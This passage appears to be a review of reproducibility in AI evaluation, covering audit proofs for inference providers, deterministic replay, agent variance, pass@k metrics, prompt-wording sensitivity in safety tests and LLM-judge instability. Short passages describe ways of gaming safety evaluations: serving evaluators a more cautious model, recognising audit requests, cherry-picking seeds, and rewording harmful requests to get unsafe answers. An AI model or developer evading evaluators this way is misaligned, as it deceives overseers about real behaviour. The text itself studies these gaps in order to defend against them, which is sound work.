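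*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the computation manageable by asking for proofs only occasionally. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the weights. An auditor then sends requests that look like any other user's. Afterwards, the auditor identifies its own requests and demands a proof for each.

The proof shows how far the logits behind the answer were from those that the committed model would give in full precision, when both follow the same tokens and route them to the same experts. It does not have to show that the provider's arithmetic was exact. Over many requests, an honest provider's rounding should produce a stable spread of small distances, while a cheaper model or a coarser number format should produce larger ones.

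Guo and colleagues assume that a provider cheats to save money and must cheat on at least 10% of requests to make it worthwhile. Suppose that the proof detects only 1% of dishonest answers and never flags an honest one. At the 10% minimum, auditing one request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the provider, and auditing about 3,000 has a 95% chance. That is a tiny share of a large service's traffic, and the prototype reduced throughput by about 1%.

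DiFR only requires the provider to use an agreed seed, but the verifier needs the weights. IMMACULATE keeps the weights secret, but the provider has to build a proof system and agree to be audited.

The assumption about money fits customers who fear that they are paying for a large model and getting a small one, but it fits safety evaluations less well. A developer that wanted to pass a test might serve the evaluator a more cautious model that costs as much or more to run, and might do so on only a handful of requests. Guo and colleagues exclude attacks that raise the provider's costs. They also assume that the provider can't distinguish the auditor's requests from ordinary ones, which is hard to guarantee when the requests come from a known test set about dangerous chemistry.

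### What a matched replay proves

A successful replay shows that a particular system produced a particular output from a particular input. This helps an assessor decide whether to trust a developer's records. It rules out invented transcripts and logs edited afterwards, and makes it unlikely that the developer tested one version and described another.

An exact match is stronger evidence when the output is longer. Many versions of a model would answer a harmful request with the same one-line refusal, so a match on that line is weak evidence of which version wrote it. If a slightly faulty copy agrees with the original on 95% of tokens, and the disagreements are spread evenly, it will match a 10-token answer about 60% of the time and a 500-token answer practically never.

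Comparing probabilities as well as tokens is a much more sensitive test, because a change in the arithmetic can change the probabilities without changing any token. For this reason, Xin and colleagues checked Detent by comparing every bit of the probabilities for the first 16 output tokens. An assessor who wants to identify the system from short answers should ask for the same data.

Replaying one run does not show what the system would do with another seed or another input. If the model refused a copyright request with seed 42, every exact replay will produce the same refusal, word for word. The assessor learns that the refusal was genuine, but not whether the model would also refuse with seed 43.

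Replay also can't show how the developer chose that run. If a model refuses only half the time, as Larsen's did on one copyright request, a developer could try 20 seeds and submit one of the refusals, and the assessor's replay would match it exactly. The simplest protection is for the assessor to choose the seeds after the developer has fixed the model and settings.

### Replay and repeated sampling together

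*Stochastic CHAOS* objects that enforced determinism hides the spread of a model's behaviour. This is a good objection to testing a product at temperature zero when its users get sampled answers. Exact repetition can make the problem worse, because a team that sees the same answer on every run may come to treat it as the model's only answer.

But exact replay does not require temperature zero. Xin and colleagues had three models each answer 512 mathematics prompts at a temperature of 1 with fixed seeds, and every answer was bit-for-bit identical when rerun in other batches. The engine removed only the variation that comes from rounding, so a new seed would still have given a new random draw with the same probabilities.

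An evaluator can therefore run the copyright prompt with 20 different seeds and report that the model refused 10 times. The assessor can replay any of the 20 runs to check that the record isn't faulty or invented, and then run 20 new seeds to see whether the refusal rate holds up. One check can't replace the other, because replaying a run adds nothing to the estimate of the refusal rate and a new run can't confirm an old transcript.

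Replay also helps explain a rare failure that repeated sampling has found. If the model complies on one seed in 500, a developer with exact replay can return to that run after each change, instead of sampling hundreds more times hoping to see the failure again.

Gond and colleagues similarly think that evaluations, safety audits and software tests need exact repetition, while creative uses benefit from variety. LLM-42 lets the user choose whether each request must be exactly repeatable.

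If a developer evaluates a model in a deterministic mode and then serves customers with the faster standard kernels, the evidence describes a slightly different system from the one in use. The difference in average scores seems small. On the 1,319 mathematics problems, Qwen3 scored between 93.5% and 94.2% with standard SGLang, SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent. Individual answers can still differ, and Xin and colleagues measured mathematics, not refusals. A developer who claims that a model never gives a certain answer should also sample the model on the kernels its customers will use.

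## Agents, where small differences grow

An agent calls a language model many times in one run, and each call depends on the results of earlier ones. A different word is often harmless in a chatbot's answer, but in an agent it can change which file the agent opens or whether a customer gets a refund. Deterministic serving makes a model call repeat exactly only if its input is the same, and an agent's input includes the results its tools return, which can vary between runs.

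### The agent loop

Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop:

1. The state is everything the system has available: the user's goal, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, the list of tools, and the condition of the outside world, such as the contents of a database.
2. The software builds a prompt from the state, and the model writes an output.
3. A parser turns the output into an action, such as a call to a tool.
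4. The tool runs and returns an observation.
5. The software adds the output, action and observation to the state, and the loop starts again.

What an agent observes after an action depends on the action and on the state of the world at that moment, so the same action can produce a different result tomorrow.

Their customer-support agent is handling a refund dispute. With the logits given earlier and a temperature of 1, it looks up the order 64% of the time, escalates the case 20%, asks for clarification 14% and denies the request 2%. Two runs would choose the same action slightly less than half the time. In the example below, they choose different actions. The tool calls are Hydari and Iqbal's, and the rest is invented.

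| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `lookup_order` for order A173 | `escalate_case`, with the reason "refund dispute" |
| Observation | The order arrived nine days ago and qualifies for a refund | The case is in a queue |
| Next action | Issue the refund | Tell the customer to wait |
| Result | The customer has the money today | A member of staff decides tomorrow, perhaps differently |

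Both tool calls start with the same characters and diverge at the name of the tool. From there the two runs have different states.

Many differences don't matter. An agent that reads two files in the opposite order may reach the same result, and Hydari and Iqbal advise evaluators to separate differences in wording from differences in action. The size of a change in the text is a poor guide to whether it matters. If one data agent selects customers whose status is "active" and another selects "active" or "pending", their queries are almost the same, but they count different sets of customers.

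### What an evaluator can replay

Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation into layers, from the choice of a token to its effect on a business.

| Layer | Example of a difference | Can an evaluator replay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | The decoder draws another token | Yes, with the same seed, settings and logits |
| Running the model | Other requests share the batch | Mostly only on servers the evaluator controls |
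| Building the prompt | A search returns other documents | Yes, by saving the whole prompt |
| Parsing and control | A timeout triggers a retry | Sometimes, if software versions and timing match |
| Tools and environment | A web page has changed | With snapshots, recorded results or stand-ins |
| Business result | A refund instead of an escalation | Not directly, only by tracing the whole run |

Recorded results and snapshots serve different purposes. A recording holds what each tool returned in one run, so it works only if the agent makes the same calls again. If the support agent looked up the order in the original run but escalates in the rerun, the recording has no result to return. Recordings are therefore suited to investigating one particular run.

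A snapshot is a copy of the files or database that the evaluator restores before every run. The agent can then take any path and still get a sensible response, so snapshots suit repeated sampling. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents this way in *SaaS-Bench*, using 106 office tasks in 23 real business applications, such as accounting and customer-record software. They ran the applications on their own machines, kept the software versions fixed and reset the data before each task.

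Nobody can take a snapshot of the whole web. Evaluators can save a page, but not the results of a search that no agent has made yet. They can set the clock on their own machine but not on someone else's server. A person who has already answered the agent's question won't answer it afresh in the same words. Evaluators often replace the person with a language model that plays the user, which makes the test cheap to repeat but adds a second system that varies.

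Timing is also hard to hold fixed. In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) describe a fault in their own coding agent, whose simultaneous tool calls could clash depending on which finished first. The final answer gave little sign of the fault, and the team found it because a review of the complete run pointed to a crash. Hydari and Iqbal recommend logging every prompt, tool call, result and retry instead of only the final answer.

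A frozen environment makes runs comparable, but deployed agents work in environments that change. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, recommend tests that deliberately change the environment, for example by renaming database fields or making tools fail. An evaluator needs a frozen environment to measure how much the agent varies by itself, and an altered one to learn whether the agent copes with change.

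### Repeating a whole benchmark

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Automated tests check whether the agent resolved each issue. They tested three open models with each of two scaffolds (the software that runs the loop around the model), at temperature zero and at the temperature the model's developer suggests. They ran every task ten times in each of these 12 configurations, for a total of 60,000 runs.

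| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean score (%) | Lowest and highest run | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 21.4–26.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 19.8–25.2 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1 | 31.4 | 28.8–32.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 18.2–21.4 | 1.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 61.8–65.0 | 1.1 |

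In each of the 12 configurations, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and six points on this benchmark is 30 tasks. The standard deviation at temperature zero ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and was never lower than at the suggested temperature. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the variation that remains at temperature zero to the serving software and the environment, but did not measure the two separately.

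They warn that a reported gain of two or three points from single runs may be noise. By their calculation, a team would need about nine runs of each agent to detect a true gain of two points reliably, and 36 to detect one point.

The setup affected scores much more than chance did. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 than at temperature 1, so an evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have badly understated that agent's ability.

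Total scores vary no more between runs than one would expect from independent chance on each task. If an agent had a 20% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points. Small differences grow within single tasks, but this does not make the total more variable, because a task that fails by luck in one run tends to be offset by another that succeeds.

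### Where two runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also measured where two runs of the same task first differed. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. In all the configurations they plotted, the split came within the first 1% of the run.

In one pair of runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B was asked to add a method to a component of Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. At token 94, one run went on to "search for" the component and the other to "check" the source code. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

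This pair shows how a change of wording can lead to a different action, but it doesn't prove that token 94 decided the result, because the runs could have split again at many later points. To test whether it did, someone would have to restart both runs many times from just after the split and compare how often each succeeds. The researchers also expect longer tasks to vary more, which is plausible, but they did not compare short tasks with long ones.

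### The same task, run again

Podivilov and colleagues ran the same 32 tests five times on an agent made by Explyt, where most of the team works. Each test paired one of 16 programming scenarios with one of two simulated users, one relaxed and one rude. They chose the model, GLM-5.1, because it was good enough to finish many tasks but unreliable enough to show variation. In automated checks, 15 tests passed in all five runs, one failed in all five, and the other 16 passed in some runs and failed in others.

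The benchmark's overall score varied little, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. It averages six components, five of which are ratings by a language model, so the automated checks count for only a sixth. Podivilov and colleagues conclude that the variation is concentrated in "a small set of unstable points", but those points make up half the tests. Some of the variation may also come from the simulated users.

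Results for individual tasks in SaaS-Bench varied more. Each task has a list of checkpoints, such as "the invoice exists", and the agent earns points for each one it meets. In three attempts at a staff-grievance task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of the 28 points. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three attempts at an expense-claim task. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.80 in its only run, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 three times. Someone who ran Qwen only once could have ranked it level with either model.

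Shi and colleagues rule out the environment because they reset it before each run, and they attribute the variation to sampling. The reset restores the data, but it doesn't control page load times or other activity on the model provider's servers, so the evidence that sampling is the only cause is incomplete. They also chose these tasks to illustrate their point. Over the whole benchmark, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, on average across four models.

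Another of their cases shows how one mistake can lead to others. Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a record for a client company, Arcturus Digital, in an accounting program. It also filled in the name of the contact person, Elena Vasquez, and the program created a personal customer under her name. The agent then attached the invoices and a payment to that record. The balance report listed "Elena Vasquez (Arcturus Digital)" with the expected $55,000, so the agent took it as confirmation. The checkpoint for the customer record was worth 1 of 33 points, but by Shi and colleagues' count, the mistake lost the agent 10.

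Although the best model earned 44% of the points, no model fully completed more than 3.8% of the tasks. Shi and colleagues explain the gap by multiplying probabilities. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each of 12 checkpoints has only a 54% chance of passing them all. That calculation assumes that checkpoints fail independently, and the Arcturus case shows that they don't. When failures cluster, a perfect run is more likely than the calculation suggests, but one early mistake also does more damage.

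### Whether better models are more consistent

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether agents become more consistent as they become more capable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents attempted 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The team excluded 24 other airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them. Each agent tried each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

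The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, as does one that fails all five. One or four successes give 0.36, and two or three give 0.04. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks. The GLM-5.1 results in AgentLens score 0.59. Pure chance scores above zero, because five tosses of a fair coin average 0.2.

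Consistency was low for every model, and the newest did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. This fits the finding that agents tended to use the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

The formula suggests a less flattering explanation for the smaller models. A weak model that fails a hard task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it, while a better model that solves it in three runs out of five scores 0.04, so the drop in consistency is a sign of progress. The measure is still useful, because an agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks is much easier to work with than one that has a 60% chance on every task, even though their average accuracy is the same.

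Other kinds of reliability did improve. Recent models broke fewer of their rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rate better. Overall reliability, which excludes rule-breaking, rose moderately on τ-bench over 24 months and barely at all on GAIA. The study used only one scaffold per benchmark, which is a limitation given how much the scaffold changed Devstral-2's scores. Its models are also older than GPT-6, so its evidence that consistency does not come automatically with capability is stronger for the period up to mid-2026 than for later models.

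### At least one success, or every one

Evaluators use two measures to describe an agent that succeeds on some runs and fails on others. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

For a single task with success rate p and independent runs, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup> and pass^k is p<sup>k</sup>. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The table gives both measures for eight runs.

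| Success rate per run | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 57% | practically 0 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 92% |

These formulas do not work on a benchmark's average score. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per run with R2E-Gym. If every task had that success rate, five runs would solve 88% of tasks at least once and 0.5% every time. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. Some tasks were easy for the agent and others nearly impossible, so repeating them changed little. An evaluator therefore has to run each task repeatedly to get either measure.

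They estimated both measures by counting over their ten runs per task. Suppose the agent solved a task in 7 of 10 runs, and k is 3. Of the 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs, 35 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 29%. Only one contains no successes, so pass@3 is 99%. The evaluator then averages over all the tasks. The method works only for k up to the number of runs, so ten runs give no direct estimate of pass^20.

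In AgentLens, the same GLM-5.1 agent passed an average of 72.5% of the tests per run, 97% at least once in five runs, and 47% in all five, so a company could truthfully advertise any of these figures.

### Matching the measure to the claim

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends choosing the measure whose definition of failure is closest to what failure means in the deployment. For safety evidence, the choice depends on whether the claim is that a system cannot do something or that it works.

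Pass@k is suited to testing a claim that a system cannot do something. Suppose an agent can break into a certain kind of server in 1% of runs. A single test will miss this 99% of the time, and the evaluator may report that the agent lacks the ability. An attacker who runs the agent 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. The claim is credible only if pass@k stays close to zero for as many attempts as an attacker could make, which may be far more than the evaluator ran.

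Retrying helps an attacker more if they can recognise a success. A break-in is obvious when it works, but someone who asks 100 times for instructions to make a dangerous chemical may get one correct answer and have no way to tell which it is. In that case pass@k overstates the danger, though it is still the cautious figure to use.

Pass^k suits claims that a system is reliable. A company that lets an agent handle refunds without supervision needs every refund to be correct. An agent that is right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting eight refunds in a row right, as the table shows. Here k should be the number of times people will rely on the agent before anyone checks its work.

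Retries can help such an agent only if there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones and failed attempts do no harm. Benchmark tests show which of five software fixes is correct, but a developer with a new bug may have no such tests. An agent that has sent a refund to the wrong customer cannot undo the mistake by trying again.

For a claim about refusals, the evaluator should use pass@k and count each harmful answer as a success, because a user who is refused can ask again. If the model refuses 90% of the time, a user who asks eight times has a 57% chance of getting the answer.

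## Prompts that mean the same and score differently

A user who gets a refusal can repeat the request or reword it. Deterministic software doesn't help an evaluator predict the response to a reworded request. If a server returns bit-for-bit identical output for identical requests, "How do I reset the alarm?" and "What's the way to reset the alarm?" will each get the same answer every time, but the two answers may differ.

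Prompts that a person would call the same question are different inputs to the model, and rewording a prompt can shift the logits much more than rounding does.

Psychologists who design questionnaires have separate names for the two kinds of stability, and *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) applies them to language models. Test-retest reliability is agreement between repeated uses of the same prompt. Parallel-forms reliability is agreement between versions of a prompt that should measure the same thing. Parallel forms of a personality questionnaire can disagree. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a model's personality profile can change when the answer options are labeled with numbers instead of letters.

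### The early findings

Researchers first measured this sensitivity on a large scale around 2024, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises the results. Sclar and colleagues varied only formatting, such as separators, capitalisation and spacing, and found that performance changed. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' rankings. Cao and colleagues found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% on the worst.

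Two prompts that seem to mean the same can score differently for several reasons. The model may be sensitive to the wording, the rewording may have changed the question, or the scoring software may have failed to recognise a correct answer. Part of the gap may also be ordinary variation between runs.

### Measuring the noise floor

To separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation, an evaluator can first measure how much the results change when the wording stays the same. This amount is the noise floor, and only variation above it counts as an effect of wording. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, used this control on 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. Each request had five wordings:

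- the original English
- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back
- a Chinese translation
- an English sentence with some of its noun phrases in Chinese
- an indirect or hypothetical question

All the wordings were prepared in advance, because a model with safety training tends to refuse or distort a harmful request when asked to rephrase it. Translation software doesn't refuse such requests, and only the indirect questions came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.

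Five models answered every wording at temperature zero, which gave 9,250 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each response contained usable harmful content. On 185 of the responses, its labels agreed well with a human's (Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

The control then works as follows:

1. Send the original wording five times.
2. Count the requests that were safe at first but got an unsafe answer on at least one repeat. This is the noise floor.
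3. Send the other wordings, and count the requests that were safe in the original but got an unsafe answer in at least one other wording.
4. Compare the two counts.

Repeating the original prompt is essential because five attempts give more chances of an unsafe answer than one, whatever the wording. When the original was repeated, none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe for either GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3's text differed in 98% of the repeats, but the judge's label never changed. When the wording changed, 9.2% of requests went from safe to unsafe for GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

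The table shows the percentage of requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single wording | At least one of five | Safe in the original, unsafe in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 |

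No single wording had the highest unsafe rate for every model. Of 20 comparisons between a rewording and the original, six showed a significant difference, and in most of those the rewording made the model safer. The requests that got unsafe answers also varied with the wording. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of the four rewordings had a higher unsafe rate than the original, yet nearly twice as many requests got an unsafe answer in at least one of the five wordings as in the original alone.

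Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 250 safe prompts, models answered 6% to 18% of the prompts in their original wording but refused them in another. The models seem to be sensitive to wording in general, not only in ways that weaken their safety training.

Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the largest effect, but the team measured the noise floor only for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. A floor of zero may not hold elsewhere, since some labels in Larsen's refusal study changed between runs even at temperature zero. Evaluators therefore have to measure the floor again for each model, judge and temperature.

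The control also can't detect a judge that makes different mistakes in different languages. The human and the judge agreed less on Chinese responses (0.82) than on English ones (0.92), so some of the newly unsafe answers may have been mislabeled. Some rewordings also changed the request. The judge rated the harmful intent as intact in 92% to 94% of the paraphrased, translated and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of the indirect questions. Dropping the versions that had lost their intent made little difference, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 27.8% to 25.9%.

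In other cases, accounting for the noise floor changes the conclusion. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a test in which the prompt included a few labeled example pictures. Changing the examples altered 6.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers, 11.4% of GPT-5.5's and 14.4% of GPT-5.4's. The OpenAI models' higher rates don't show that they are more sensitive to the examples, because rerunning the unchanged prompt altered almost as many of their answers. Changing the examples had only 1.2 to 1.3 times the effect of a plain rerun for the OpenAI models, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 times for Claude and a Qwen model.

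### Typos, padding and synonyms

Two other studies from 2026 cover many more kinds of rewording, although neither measured a noise floor. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in eight public benchmarks, six of them multiple-choice. They grouped the changes into four kinds:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces and split words
- padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt
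- added context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase
- paraphrases written by GPT-4o

A model judge and three human annotators checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% still contained everything needed to answer them. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
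|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model lost accuracy when prompts contained typos or similar changes. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. The smallest losses in the table may be noise, because the lowest of several scores tends to fall below the original score by chance.

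A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two models with almost equal scores is enough to count. Some changes affected the ranking far more than others. The Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.63 to 0.67 for added quotation marks or blank lines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for split words or spaces around punctuation.

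Romanou and colleagues also estimate that wording accounts for roughly half of the variation in whether answers are right or wrong for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. They describe these shares as upper bounds because they ran each prompt only once, so the shares include ordinary run-to-run variation.

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rewording on 23 models at temperature zero. A language model made two versions of each test, one that replaced words with synonyms and one that kept the words but changed the grammar, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one. The table shows the average loss in score.

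| Benchmark | Synonyms | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions (percentage points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD, questions about a Wikipedia passage (points of F1, a measure of word overlap) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA, clinical cases (points out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

The loss from synonyms on MMLU is far too large to be run-to-run noise, since the test has more than 15,000 questions. However, part of it comes from rewordings that change what a question tests, rather than from a weakness in the models. The example Kostić and colleagues print is a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose best-known idea is the "hierarchy of needs". In the reworded version, the correct answer is "ladder of necessities", and "homeostatic regulation" becomes "equilibrium regulation". A student who knew Maslow's theory might hesitate too, because the question now also tests whether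 the reader can undo the rewording.

This may explain why the two studies' paraphrase results differ. In Brittlebench, most models lost less than a point when GPT-4o rewrote the questions, while in the other study synonyms lowered most models' MMLU scores by 7 to 10 points. Replacing technical terms in the answer options probably lowers scores more than rephrasing the question does.

Rewording lowered larger models' scores more than smaller models' on MMLU and less on the other two benchmarks. The MMLU result is partly because the smallest models scored little better than guessing, or worse, so they had few correct answers to lose.

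### Whether newer models are more robust

Newer models seem to have fewer extreme failures. The 45-point gap for Llama 2 is much larger than the 6.5-point loss for Claude Opus 4.5, though the two figures come from different tests and are only roughly comparable. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) reports that emotional stories added to academic, financial and medical cases shifted models' decisions by less than 1% on average. The result was similar for commercial and open models.

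*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) argues that a model becomes more robust to rewording as it gets better at the task. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found no significant link between a model's size and the gap between its scores on its best and worst prompts. These findings are compatible because a larger model is not always better at a particular task. If robustness does improve with task performance, evaluators should expect the most sensitivity to wording on tasks that a model has only partly mastered, which are often the tasks that tests of dangerous abilities have to measure.

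### When the test is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities the model gives to each answer option and count the highest as its choice, instead of using the answer it writes. If a prompt leads the model to begin with "The correct answer is", those probabilities may be a poor guide to which option it would have picked.

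They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the answers both with rigid rules like this and with a model judge that was given the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% under the rigid rules, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 percentage points under the rigid rules and half a point with the judge.

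A judge isn't always necessary. For mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as the judge. Human annotators checked 600 answers per benchmark and largely agreed with the judge, so the improvement does not come from the judge accepting every answer.

Better scoring removed most of the variation in the average, but many individual answers still changed. According to the human labels, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was correct for 27% of the questions, and for 48% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Some of these changes may be ordinary run-to-run variation, which Hua and colleagues did not measure. Similarly, a model's unsafe rate on harmful requests could stay level while different requests failed.

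Vague prompts are another possible cause. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) compares minimal prompts with prompts that contain proper instructions, and finds that the minimal ones cause much of the variation. The models' internal values often contained the information needed for the right answer even when a minimal prompt did not produce that answer. This is a good reason to write clear prompts when testing what a model can do, but a weaker reason to dismiss the variation when testing a product, because many users will write vague prompts.

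### The judge's instructions

The wording of the judge's prompt can also change a safety result without any change in the model under test. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, ran six models once on each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature zero, label all the responses under 12 versions of the judge's instructions.

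The versions differed in two planned ways. They asked the judge either to check the response claim by claim or to give a single overall verdict, and they either gave it the role of an expert or used neutral language. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations, all with the same definition of harm.

DeepSeek V3's measured harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, although the responses being judged were identical. Most of this gap came from simply rewording the prompt. When the prompt asked for claim-by-claim checking and gave the judge an expert role, the three wordings produced rates of 15.3%, 13.3% and 33.3%. One wording tended to give the highest rates in every combination of checking method and role. Its expert versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", while the others used phrases such as "senior AI safety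 evaluator".

Other models' rates varied less. GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%, and the average gap across the six models was 13.4 points. As in Larsen's study, copyright requests were by far the least stable, with a gap of 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 points for the next category. They make up a quarter of the test, so they alone could change the overall rate by about 10 points.

Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which version is closest to the truth. It also used one verdict per response, so it doesn't measure the judge's randomness. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar effect in a different task, using a judge to find errors in models' reasoning. The judge's success at spotting omissions varied by 59 points across judge prompts, though its detection of contradictions stayed high under two of them.

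### The judge's randomness

Judges are more consistent at temperature zero, but still not fully repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to zero cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between repeated trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero on Google's cloud platform. On tests where the judge picks the better of two answers, the chance that two runs disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on about one comparison in eight, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

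Most of this noise averages out over hundreds of comparisons. Gemini ranked the same five models highest in all ten runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three changed in more than half of the pairs of runs on one benchmark. Changing the judge mattered more. On a ten-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average of 7.64, and Gemini gave them 9.58.

An evaluator who reports a margin of error should include both the judge's randomness and the wording of the judge's prompt. With 400 requests and a harmful-response rate of 13.3%, the usual margin is about 3 points either way and covers only the choice of requests, while the gap between judge prompts is 24 points. Testing ten times as many requests would shrink the margin to about 1 point and average out most of the judge's random errors. The gap between prompts would remain, because a strict wording pushes every result in the same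 direction.

Few evaluators report even the simpler kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Ayyagari recommends running a judge at least five times and publishing results from more than one judge. An evaluator can also average a judge's scores across several wordings of its instructions. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested this with 15 wordings and two benchmarks on seven models that label combinations of images and text as safe or unsafe. On a standard measure of probability quality, the average of all 15 beat the best single wording in 13 of the 14 pairs of model and benchmark. Averaging three wordings achieved about 60% of the improvement that all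 15 gave over a typical single wording.

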